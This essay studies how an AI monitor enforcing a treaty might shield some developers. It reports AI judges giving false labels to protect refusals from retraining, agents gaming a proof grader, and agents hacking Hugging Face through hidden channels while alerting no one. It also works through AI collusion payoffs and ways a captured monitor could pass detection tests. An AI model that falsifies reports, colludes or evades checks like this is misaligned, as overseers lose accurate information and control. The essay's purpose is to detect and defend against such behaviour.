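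The bias was stronger when one participant from the other group gave the correct answer. Models then followed their own group's wrong majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. If this carried over to monitoring, Alder's accurate complaint about Birch might make a monitor from Birch's family less willing to believe that Birch had misbehaved.

All these results come from models that had to answer immediately. When the researchers asked them to reason first, the rates were 6.7% with no groups, 8.1% for the model's own group and 5.6% for the other group, and neither difference was significant. A small bias remained for Blue and Green. An AI monitor would normally reason before it accused anyone, so this bias is probably minor. Reasoning isn't a general remedy, though, because it didn't protect against the bias that Khullar and colleagues found.

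### Changing a verdict because of its consequences

The experiment closest to selective enforcement, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), varies what a verdict will be used for. While reviewing safety tests at Anthropic, the researchers had noticed that a Claude model serving as judge sometimes gave the wrong label to other Claude models that disobeyed instructions on ethical grounds.

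They then assembled 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an operator's instruction. The operator wants help with experiments meant to cause distress in AI systems in ten of them, and help running a system for surveillance of citizens in the other eight. The judge reads a transcript and has to say whether the model followed its operator's instructions, which doesn't require approving of them. The correct label is "non-compliant" every time.

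In the main version, the prompt adds that the judge's own developer will use "non-compliant" transcripts as negative examples in training. An accurate label would therefore help to train future models not to refuse in similar cases. Another version leaves out this consequence. Each percentage comes from 90 calls to one model.

| Judge | Wrong labels when accuracy would discourage refusals | Wrong labels with no stated consequence |
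| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

A third version reverses the consequence. Developers would use "compliant" transcripts as negative examples, so accurate labels would help preserve the refusals. The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, but the judges' wrong labels fell to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8.

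This is the pattern a captured monitor would need. It also shows how a test could mislead overseers, since someone who tested Opus 4.8 only in the reversed version would have concluded that it was an excellent judge.

The judges often understood what they were doing. In one case, the summarised reasoning of Sonnet 4.6 describes the request as "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself." The overseers had asked a factual question, and the judge gave a false answer because it objected to what they would do with the true one. Many readers will sympathise because the judge was protecting a refusal to help with mass surveillance, but a monitor with worse values could also give false answers to protect behaviour it favours.

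Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the main version: 11.1% for GPT-5.5, 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4 and 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these rates as a ranking, because they chose transcripts about causes that Claude models tend to care about and didn't search equally hard for causes that might sway a GPT or Gemini judge.

The experiment can't show whether Claude judges were protecting Claude or protecting the refusals, because every model they judged was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning is about its own future versions, and some objects to training any AI out of refusing harmful requests. The test doesn't show what the judges would have done for a GPT model that refused on the same grounds. If they had protected it equally, they would be favouring a kind of behaviour in any model that showed it. A treaty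 monitor with that preference could still favour a company whose models behaved that way over its rivals.

Wrong labels fell sharply under a stricter definition of non-compliance, which counted any refusal or delay, even for ethical reasons. The rate dropped to 6.7% for Mythos Preview and to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the other Claude judges. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time under this definition. Several other judges gave fewer wrong labels mostly because they gave no valid label at all, which happened in 75.6% of Mythos Preview's calls. Most of these invalid responses were deliberate refusals.

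The researchers also went back to the looser definition and added an official option to decline. Claude judges mostly declined, and none ever chose the correct label. Some still chose the wrong one, at rates from 4.4% for Mythos Preview to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. These wrong answers are hard to attribute to a badly worded question, since the judge could have declined.

Declining to judge a case is honest when the overseers expect a verdict on every case, because they can see which verdicts are missing. But in the treaty example the monitor reports only violations, so declining to judge Birch would look the same as finding nothing wrong.

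The behaviour also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had models conduct an entire safety test of another model, write a report and attach a label. When a "non-compliant" label meant the other model would be retrained to remove its refusal, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 7 of 10, while GPT-5.4 never did. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs produced a wrong label. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the other model's refusal in its report and then labelled it compliant. A system that collected only the labels would have missed the refusal.

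All of these cases are simulations, and the researchers were looking for failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often deployed judges mislabel cases. The set of 18 transcripts is small, and a few labels are open to dispute. The change within each model when only the consequence differs is much stronger evidence, because neither the small set nor the disputable labels explain it.

### Could this become a plan against rivals?

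A captured monitor can remove its rivals only if it keeps reporting them, and these experiments show little sign of that. The badly behaved peers in Potter and colleagues' work were the closest thing to rivals, and the graders partly protected even them. If the monitor in the treaty example were that lenient, Alder might go unreported too.

The distrust of outsiders that Soffer and colleagues measured is a little closer to hostility. But it consisted of disbelieving wrong answers, which harms no one, and reasoning mostly removed it.

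In the mislabelling experiment, the judges considered what their verdicts would cause and chose accordingly, which is an important part of planning. But they could read the consequence in one sentence of the prompt, next to a single transcript. To run a campaign against its rivals, a monitor would have to work out for itself who benefits from each report, remember or rediscover this over many cases, and hide the pattern from people looking for it. The Claude judges did little to hide anything, and often refused openly or wrote their motives into their reasoning.

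These results aren't strong evidence that current models wouldn't form such a plan, because the experiments gave them little opportunity to do so. The graders and judges dealt with one party at a time and had no competitor whose removal would help them. A name-swapping test would come closer to measuring selective enforcement if the monitor also had a reason to prefer one of the two parties.

Ordinary leniency could do some of the same damage. Suppose that the monitor in the six-developer example has no plan but is somewhat protective of Birch and Cedar, whose systems it has worked with before. It reports 60% of their violations and 90% of everyone else's. These rates are invented, since no experiment has measured them for developers. If every report still closes a developer for good, Birch and Cedar each have a 37% chance of being open after five years, compared with 21% for each of the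 other four. If the monitor didn't report Birch in a given year, there would be a 15% chance that Birch had broken the rule that year, but overseers who trusted the monitor would put the chance at 4%. They might also find no hostility to Alder in the monitor's reasoning, because its bias is leniency toward Birch and Cedar.

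## Would other AI systems expose a selective monitor or side with it?

A captured monitor can hide Birch's violations because nobody else examines Birch's records. The main hope is that several monitors from different makers will examine the same records and check one another. This could work even with biased monitors if they protect different developers. Suppose one monitor protects Birch and Cedar, another protects Dogwood and Elm, and each reports 90% of the violations by developers it doesn't protect. No developer is protected by both monitors, so their combined recall is at least 90% for all six.

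But the two monitors could make a deal. If the first stops reporting Dogwood and Elm, and the second stops reporting Birch and Cedar, only Alder and Fir still face enforcement. The overseers would have been better off with the first monitor alone.

### Why collusion could be hard to keep up

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can prevent such deals through how they set up the systems. He was writing about systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level and might deceive their users in pursuit of unintended goals. He disputed the common objection that such systems would inevitably collude if used to check one another, arguing that collusion is robust only under certain conditions, most of which designers can avoid.

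In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay that reprints the argument, Drexler says collusion is easier when the participants are few, have similar histories and goals, can communicate freely, and make repeated decisions that the others can observe. It is also easier if they all know that these conditions hold, and if the scheme can survive a few defectors. Collusion becomes harder when designers reverse these conditions, and Drexler thinks they have ordinary reasons to do so. For example, competing systems and varied critics produce better answers, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results.

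A conspiracy to hide a violation is very vulnerable to defectors, because one accurate report on Birch is enough to send inspectors there. If ten monitors read Birch's records and each has an 80% chance of staying silent, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stay silent is about 11%.

A treaty body could meet only some of Drexler's conditions. Few companies can build the most capable systems, and their training may be similar. Monitors would also do the same job for years and could see which reports led to closures. The overseers could reduce the last problem by using a fresh copy of a monitor for each case and withholding other monitors' reports from it, but they can't easily increase the number of companies that can build such systems.

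### Why rivals might keep each other's secrets

Two AIs with different goals can still have reason to cooperate. Suppose each wants all the world's computing power for a different purpose. Each would rather have half of it, or a coin toss for all of it, than let people shut them both down. They would have no reason to cooperate only if anything that helped one hurt the other equally, and developers don't know how to give AIs such precisely opposed goals.

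A monitor that has found a misaligned AI at Alder can also offer, from the start, to leave that AI out of its reports in return for help, such as silence about Birch. The AI at Alder may know about the monitor's omissions, in which case each could expose the other. That gives both a reason to keep the bargain even if neither trusts the other's goodwill. In the scenarios described earlier, the AIs behind Consensus-1 made a larger bargain of this kind.

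The bargain is harder to keep when more AIs have to join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control of the world's resources is worth 100 to each AI, and that the AIs will divide it equally if nobody informs. If one informs, the overseers shut down the rest and give the informer something worth 10, such as permission to keep running. Each AI thinks every other AI has an 80% chance of staying silent.

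| AIs in the bargain | Equal share | Value of silence if the others decide independently | Value of silence if the others all decide alike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 25 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 5.5 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 |

An AI does better by informing when silence is worth less than 10. If the others decide independently, it stays silent in a group of four but informs in a group of six. If they all decide alike, perhaps because of similar training, it stays silent even in a group of six. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest for large, varied groups, and the opposing argument is strongest for two or three capable AIs or many that think alike.

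Drexler also relies on designers to restrict communication between AIs. The opposing view is that such restrictions may not matter, because sufficiently capable AIs could predict one another's choices and stay silent whenever they expected enough of the others to do the same.

Pessimists expect AIs to understand one another well enough to trust each other to keep a deal, and they think people understand AIs too poorly to join one. Optimists reply that coalitions between AIs are temporary, because an AI that becomes strong enough to take everything has a reason to betray its partner. A weaker AI might therefore do better to side with people from the beginning.

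The size of the reward for informing may determine whether a misaligned AI informs. If overseers would shut it down along with the others, its reward is zero, and it does better by staying silent in every row of the table. An aligned AI, however, would inform without a reward. The pessimistic argument assumes that every AI with the evidence would stay silent if it gained enough by doing so, so a single honest monitor that could see Birch's records could break the deal.

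Current systems may negotiate poorly. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

### The mathematics agents that objected

A Google DeepMind experiment designed to study collaboration offers some evidence about what AIs do when others around them break the rules. tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and five colleagues posted the results on 3 September 2026 as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*.

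The experiment used 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions but different mathematical personas. The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library of every proof that the automatic grader had accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that it would be caught and earn no credit.

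The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one found it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. Other agents learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that 9% of the agents exploited the flaw, 5% joined them after hesitating, 24% objected or raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed. So about 63% of the agents that noticed the cheating opposed it.

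One objector warned other agents privately, filed formal complaints and stopped working in protest. Another tested the flaw to confirm it worked, then declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. Even some of the agents that had cheated suggested fixes. But the complaints went to a feedback channel that nobody watched during the run, and the objectors had no way to remove fake proofs from the library.

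These results give Drexler some support, because similar training evidently doesn't guarantee similar conduct. Copies of a single model took opposite sides without anyone telling them to, and The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs.

However, the honest agents had a reason to object that another monitor might not have. Each problem closed to everyone once an agent had solved it, so the cheats were taking problems away from the rest, whereas a monitor loses nothing when a colleague leaves Birch out of its reports. The fake proofs were also in a library that every agent could read, and most agents still missed them. An omission leaves no such file, so a second monitor would need its own access to Birch's records to notice it.

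One of the agents that changed sides had at first taken seriously the threat of receiving no credit, but after seeing cheating go unpunished, it wrote that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". A monitor that saw another monitor's omissions go unnoticed for years might reach the same conclusion.

### The agents that told nobody

OpenAI's agents behaved much worse in July 2026, when the company was testing several models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI says the models, which had reduced safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI didn't know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

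*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave the three data and computing credits but no payment, and could remove non-public information from their report.

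They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they wanted to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

No agent is known to have alerted people. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered doing so, none of which tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task, and some saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

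Many of the agents knew that the attack was out of bounds. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But such scruples rarely changed what agents did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

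The agents also developed some of the trust that a lasting bargain would need. They adopted rules for vetoing one another's actions and began to sign messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. A few traded favours explicitly. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which suggests that an AI might help others even if it gained nothing itself.

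Self-interest still seems to have been the more common motive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI system labeled the agents' motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

Restricting communication, as Drexler recommends, has failed more than once. Clark writes that in June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left 18,000 posts on a German wiki, although they were only supposed to read the internet.

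Several differences could explain why so many of DeepMind's agents objected and almost none of OpenAI's tried to stop the others. DeepMind's agents had a channel for complaints and were competing for problems, whereas OpenAI's shared an aim and lost nothing when others cheated. The models also differed, and OpenAI's main one was unusually persistent. According to tbreak, Paglieri's team contrasts its open channels with the hidden ones in which other researchers had seen little dissent. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that used the message board, so their figures exclude any that found it but didn't use it.

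Neither case tests AIs from different developers. DeepMind used a single model, and OpenAI's agents all ran on OpenAI models. In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the main model involved was an internal one.

### What is an accusation by another AI worth?

Monitors from different companies may still share biases, since the companies may use similar data and methods. The leniency toward peers facing shutdown, described earlier, appeared in models from several companies.

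Suppose the first monitor hides all of Birch's violations, and there is a 50% chance that the second does too. Otherwise, the second reports 90% of them. If neither monitor reports Birch, the chance that Birch broke the rule is about 19%, compared with 30% when there is only the first monitor. Adding the second monitor therefore reduces the real risk by about a third, but overseers who think both monitors are honest and independent will reduce their estimate by about nine-tenths, to 0.4%.

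When one monitor accuses another, the overseers have to consider what the accuser gains. A monitor built by Alder would benefit if Birch closed, even if Birch had done nothing wrong. A captured monitor could also try to discredit an honest one to avoid exposure, as Agent-4 did with Elara-3 in the mutual evaluation described earlier. If overseers believe whichever AI is more persuasive, a second monitor could make matters worse.

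The accuser's motives matter much less if the overseers can check the claim themselves. Flemmi's information about the Mafia was useful to the FBI even though he wanted his competitors in prison. A general claim that the first monitor is biased would be very hard to check, but if the accuser says that Birch carried out an undeclared run on particular machines in March, inspectors can examine those machines. Once inspectors confirm the run, the overseers can ask whether the first monitor saw the evidence and, if so, why it didn't report it.

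An AI system that catches a selective monitor also needs a way to report it. Overseers could tell each monitor that reporting other monitors is part of its job and give it a channel that a person reads. This would remove two of the reasons OpenAI's agents gave for not alerting anyone, though it wouldn't persuade a monitor that had already agreed to keep quiet.

The overseers also need records that the AIs can't alter. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked results. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out having missed better fakes.

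Even with reliable records, people may need an AI to read them. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledge that they would have struggled to tell if it was misleading them, and their finding that no agent alerted people depends partly on its searches. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those researchers could repeat the searches with a model from another company and read a random sample of the transcripts themselves.

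## How could overseers detect violations that a monitor leaves out?

Overseers can look for signs of omission in the monitor's reports, which takes little effort but is rarely conclusive. They can also collect a set of violations selected without the monitor's involvement and check how many it reported. This takes more work, but it lets them estimate the monitor's recall for each developer.

### Comparing report rates

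The simplest test is to count the reports on each developer and calculate how often an honest monitor would produce such uneven counts. Suppose the treaty body in the six-developer example fines violators instead of closing them, so all six are still open after five years, and the monitor has never reported Birch or Cedar. An honest monitor has nothing to report about a given developer in 73% of years, so the probability that it would report neither in five years is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4%.

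This is fairly strong evidence if the overseers suspected Birch and Cedar before they looked at the record, but very weak evidence otherwise. Six developers form 15 pairs, each with the same 4% chance of being silent, so an honest monitor leaves about 0.64 silent pairs on average. The chance that it leaves at least one is about 36%.

To name a pair in advance, overseers need some other reason for suspicion, such as a shared owner or a model with the same origins as the monitor. Without one, they can wait until the expected number of silent pairs falls to about 0.03 after ten years, but by then the monitor may have done most of its damage. They could get results sooner by counting minor breaches, such as late declarations, because these happen more often. But a captured monitor could report every late declaration by Birch and hide only Birch's undeclared training runs.

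The calculation also assumes that all six developers break the rule equally often. If Birch and Cedar are more careful and break it in only 10% of years, there is a 39% chance (0.91¹⁰) that an honest monitor would report neither of them in five years. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, call this the denominator problem, since comparing rates requires knowing how many violations there were to find.

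Clinical researchers use report rates to find drug trial centres that under-report patients' medical problems. *A key risk indicator approach to central statistical monitoring* flagged any centre that reported serious problems at half the median rate or less. Such a rule would be hard to apply to six developers, because even an honest monitor has a 21% chance of reporting nothing about a given developer in five years.

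The method works better with more data. *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting* describes software that can adequately identify under-reporting sites about 30% of the way through a trial. But the drug company Merck found that 30% of the sites with known lapses involving adverse event reports had an above-average reporting rate, and the software can't detect those sites. Birch could likewise file an average number of reports and still be hiding its worst violations.

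Overseers can avoid much of the denominator problem by comparing several monitors on the same material. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates, and scored how favourable each response was. They looked at whether a company's own models were gentler about its scandals than other models were, since milder scandals should have drawn gentler responses from every company's models.

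They found strong evidence of this for xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, even after correcting for having tested seven companies, but not for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The effect for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean its models were entirely favourable to xAI and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. A difference this size would be hard to notice in a few conversations.

A treaty body could give the same records to monitors from several companies and check whether one is more lenient toward Birch than the others. This comparison would miss any leniency that all the monitors share. The study measured the tone of discussions about news stories, so it can't show whether the same models would leave a violation out of a report.

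### Comparing hit rates

Researchers who study biased policing face the same denominator problem. Between January 1995 and September 1996, 80% of the drivers whom Maryland state police searched on I-95 were African American, compared with 18% of the drivers on the road. The police might have been prejudiced, or they might have been responding to a racial difference in how often drivers carried drugs.

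The economist Gary Becker suggested looking at the results of decisions instead of their frequency, which is called the outcome test. If a bank sets a higher standard for minority applicants, those who get loans should repay them more often than white borrowers do. If police search black drivers on weaker evidence, those searches should have a lower hit rate, which is the share of searches that find something, such as drugs.

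*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) gave the test a formal basis. In their model, police try to get the most convictions for their effort, and drivers weigh the gain from carrying drugs against the risk of a search. If one group carries drugs more often, police search it more, which discourages carrying until searches of that group find drugs no more often than searches of others. Unprejudiced police may therefore search the groups at different rates, but their hit rates should be equal.

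Knowles and colleagues applied this to nearly 1,600 searches in Maryland. About 63% of the drivers searched were African American. The hit rates were 34% for African American drivers and 32% for white drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for Hispanic drivers was only 11%, though fewer than 100 of them were searched. Under the model, the data were consistent with no prejudice against African American drivers but suggested prejudice against Hispanic drivers.

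A monitor's hit rate for a developer is its precision, the share of its reports on that developer that inspectors confirm. The outcome test can catch a double standard of evidence. If the monitor reported Alder on weak evidence but Birch only when it was certain, inspectors would confirm nearly every report on Birch and a smaller share of those on Alder, so the warning sign would be an unusually high hit rate for Birch.

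But a monitor can judge both companies by the same standard and then withhold most of what it finds at one of them. Suppose it finds 100 suspicious cases at each company, of which 80 are real violations. It reports all 100 of Alder's cases and a random ten of Birch's.

| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicious cases | 100 | 100 |
| Reports filed | 100 | 10 |
| Reports that inspectors confirm | 80 | about 8 |
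| Hit rate | 80% | about 80% |
| Share of the real cases reported | 100% | about 10% |

The monitor passes the hit-rate comparison even though it has left out nine-tenths of Birch's violations. In the six-developer example, it never reports Birch, so overseers have no hit rate for Birch to compare. Knowles and colleagues could infer something from equal hit rates because they assumed that police want convictions. A captured monitor shields Birch, so their reasoning doesn't apply to it.

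A monitor can also have high precision and low recall without being biased. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models searched program files for known security flaws. When C files contained nine flaws each, everything Qwen2.5-32B reported was real, but it found only about 15% of the flaws. With one flaw per file, it found 70%. The paper describes this as a tendency to stop after finding a few problems. If Birch had more violations than Alder, a captured monitor could use this tendency as an excuse for missing a larger share of Birch's.

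The outcome test can also make an honest enforcer look biased. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, while black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. They apply the same standard to both groups, yet their hit rates are 75% for white drivers and 50% for black drivers. The same could happen to an honest monitor if Birch's chips left clearer traces than Alder's.

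Simoiu and colleagues developed a better test that estimates the standard of evidence itself, but they applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops, while a treaty body might have only a few dozen reports. The conclusions also depend heavily on the model. Dharmapala and Ross (2003), in a paper also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, accounted for the many offenders police never see and for two levels of offense seriousness. They found that the same Maryland data were then consistent both with prejudice against African American men and with no prejudice.

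### Checking against a second source

Inspectors, whistleblowers or a separate analysis of power use may uncover some violations without the monitor's help. The share of these that the monitor had already reported is an estimate of its recall, the fraction of all violations that it reports. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases of a disease a surveillance system has missed.

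If the monitor reports *A* violations, the second source finds *B*, and *M* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

total = *A* × *B* / *M*.

The monitor's estimated recall, *A* divided by the total, is therefore *M*/*B*.

Serious violations may be too rare for this, since the six developers would commit only about nine in five years. Suppose the treaty also covers smaller breaches, and that the monitor and a second source find the following:

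| | Four rivals | Birch and Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaches the monitor reported | 27 | 0 |
| Breaches the second source found | 10 | 8 |
| Breaches on both lists | 9 | 0 |
| Estimated recall | 90% | 0% |
| Range consistent with the data (95% confidence) | at least 61% | at most 31% |

For small numbers, researchers often use Chapman's version of the formula, which *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* applies to food poisoning:

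total = (*A* + 1)(*B* + 1) / (*M* + 1) − 1.

For the rivals, this gives 28 × 11 / 10 − 1, or 29.8 breaches. The two lists contain 28 between them, so both sources probably missed about two. For Birch and Cedar, the basic formula requires dividing by zero. Chapman's version gives eight, the number the second source found, so it doesn't help estimate how many remain hidden.

Overseers can detect the bias without knowing the total number of breaches. The second source found 18 breaches, nine of which the monitor had reported. If the monitor reported breaches regardless of who committed them, the chance that all nine would belong to rivals is about one in 4,900. The test can work with fewer cases. If the monitor had reported all three breaches by rivals and none of the three by allies, the chance would be one in 20.

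The comparison depends on keeping the second source separate from the monitor. If the monitor learns what inspectors have found at Birch before overseers compare the two lists, it can file the same findings and appear to have excellent recall. If inspectors visit only the places the monitor recommends, they will find mostly what it has already reported. Overseers also have to recognise when two reports describe the same breach, and should compare breaches that are about equally easy to find.

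A blind spot that both sources share is harder to fix. Suppose Birch has committed 30 breaches, 18 of them in a data centre that neither source can observe. Of the other 12, the monitor reports nine and the second source finds eight, with six on both lists. The estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, which implies that the monitor reported 75% of the breaches. It actually reported 9 of 30, or 30%. Because the figures are consistent with each other, they give the overseers no reason to suspect that 18 breaches are missing.

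If the second source protects Birch completely, it finds nothing there, and the overseers can't calculate the monitor's recall. With only two sources, they also can't test whether the sources are independent, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources.

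Adding more language models may not help much. In an early version of the benchmark in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two leading models checked 40 sets of test cases and approved all of them. A simple statistical check then found that the value that didn't belong was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a pattern both models had missed.

In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six models on records of AI agents doing medical tasks, some with deliberately inserted errors. Combining all six was only slightly better than using the best one, because they mostly made the same mistakes. A majority of the models caught 87% of the errors. Adding a rule-based checker, which caught only 71% by itself, raised this to 97%.

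The agents in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) sometimes claimed to have completed tasks when they hadn't. When a small statistical classifier and a language model each flagged 10% of the records, the classifier caught 72% of the false claims and the model caught 13%. Each caught some that the other missed. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so people would have to check what it flagged, but it could be useful as a second source alongside the monitor.

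Some developers already compare AI monitors' findings with those of human reviewers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that reviewed the work of a company's transaction agents. Overall, the model caught roughly 18% of the recurring problems that human reviewers separately confirmed. The paper treats that figure as a rough estimate because the batches weren't directly comparable.

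OpenAI reports a much better result for the monitor that watches its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. The strength of this evidence depends on how many reports there were. If there were only three, a monitor with 37% recall would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. Catching all of 30 would be good evidence of recall above 90%. Employees also tend to notice obvious problems, which a monitor is likely to catch too.

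### Planting violations

Overseers can create violations themselves instead of searching for them. They secretly stage an undeclared run at Birch, or add records of one to the data the monitor receives, and check whether the monitor reports it. They have to file a sealed description of the test beforehand so that nobody penalises Birch for it.

An honest monitor that detects 90% of violations will miss a planted violation 10% of the time, so a single miss is not conclusive. It will miss two independently planted violations only 1% of the time. If overseers initially think there is a 10% chance that the monitor hides every violation by a rival, they should raise that estimate to about 53% after one miss and about 92% after two.

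Those numbers apply to a developer the overseers have chosen in advance. If they plant two violations at each of the six developers, an honest monitor has about a 6% chance of missing both at one or more of them. With three at each, the chance of missing all three somewhere falls to 0.6%, but the overseers need 18 plants. The plants must also differ. If two involve the same unfamiliar chip, a monitor that misses one will probably miss the other, so the chance of missing both is higher than 1%.

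Overseers need to plant far more violations to detect a milder bias. If they planted two at Birch, a monitor that reports 60% of Birch's violations and 90% of everyone else's would miss both only 16% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, overseers would need to plant about 32 violations at allies and 32 at rivals.

The test fails if the monitor can tell planted violations from real ones.

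Realistic planted test cases take a lot of work to prepare, as the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, shows. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its staff create false cases with invented names, plausible addresses and genuine police packaging. A separate quality division prepares most of the evidence, such as blood with a known alcohol content, and sends it through the normal police system. From 2015 to 2018 the laboratory submitted 973 of these samples, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

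The secrecy is worth the trouble because people often behave differently when they know someone is testing them, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised test samples than on samples they knew were tests.

Houston's laboratory has to keep false DNA profiles out of the national database, so its planted DNA samples test the analysis but not the database search. A treaty body's tests would have similar limits. Planting a false record in the data that the monitor reads tests whether it reports what it finds, but not whether it would have chosen to look at Birch. A monitor that protects only one model at Birch might also report every false record planted elsewhere in the company.

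Ghafouri's medical study is a good example of testing AI monitors with planted errors. It started with records of tasks that agents had done correctly, then changed one thing in each copy, such as a drug dose or a required blood test. This produced 416 faulty records, each paired with its correct original. The originals are needed to measure false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything will catch every planted error. When the monitors saw only the agents' final answers, they flagged 56% of the correct records and couldn't distinguish them from the faulty ones.

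The results also show why overseers need to plant the same kinds of violations among rivals and allies. With the full records, a majority of judges caught every wrong dose but only 35% of the cases in which an agent misreported a value. If overseers planted wrong doses at Alder and misreported values at Birch, an honest judge would look heavily biased. Similarly, the study's judges initially seemed to favour agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared once Ghafouri accounted for the type of error.

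OpenAI has also used deliberate tests on its internal monitor. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts in five months, and that many of these came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour. Calculating recall would also require the number of attempts that triggered no alert.

### Choosing between the tests

| Test | Cost | Speed | Main assumption | How a captured monitor could pass |
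| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report rates | Very low | Years, if violations are rare | Developers break the rules about equally often | Report allies' minor violations |
| Hit rates | Low, if inspectors already check reports | Once each developer has enough reports | The monitor wants to report every violation it can prove | Withhold allies' violations at random |
| Second source | High | Months or years | The two sources fail independently | Hide what the other source can't see |
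| Planted violations | Moderate for each plant | As fast as the monitor normally reports | Plants resemble real violations | Report only the plants |

Overseers could use the cheap comparison of report rates to decide where to spend money on the other methods. For example, if the monitor has reported no violations at Birch or Cedar after five years, inspectors could plant two at each company. An honest monitor would miss all four only once in 10,000 tests. The planted violations provide new evidence, so it doesn't matter that the overseers chose the two companies because they had no reports.

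A second source is still useful even if the monitor reports every planted violation, because it can find kinds of real violations that the overseers never thought to imitate. But it takes longer and can't reveal anything that both sources miss. Comparing hit rates is the least useful of the four methods for finding omissions, although it takes little effort and might expose a monitor that requires stronger evidence against its allies.

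Developers and researchers have started to measure what AI monitors miss, but mostly as a single figure or by type of misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), for example, measures the miss rates and false alarms of language models used as monitors across three categories: safety and permission violations, sycophancy and bias, and exploiting loopholes in a task. No published test appears to measure one monitor's miss rate separately for competing developers. Researchers could run one with existing methods by combining planted violations with the name-swapping test described earlier.

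## Which rules limit the harm a selective monitor can do?

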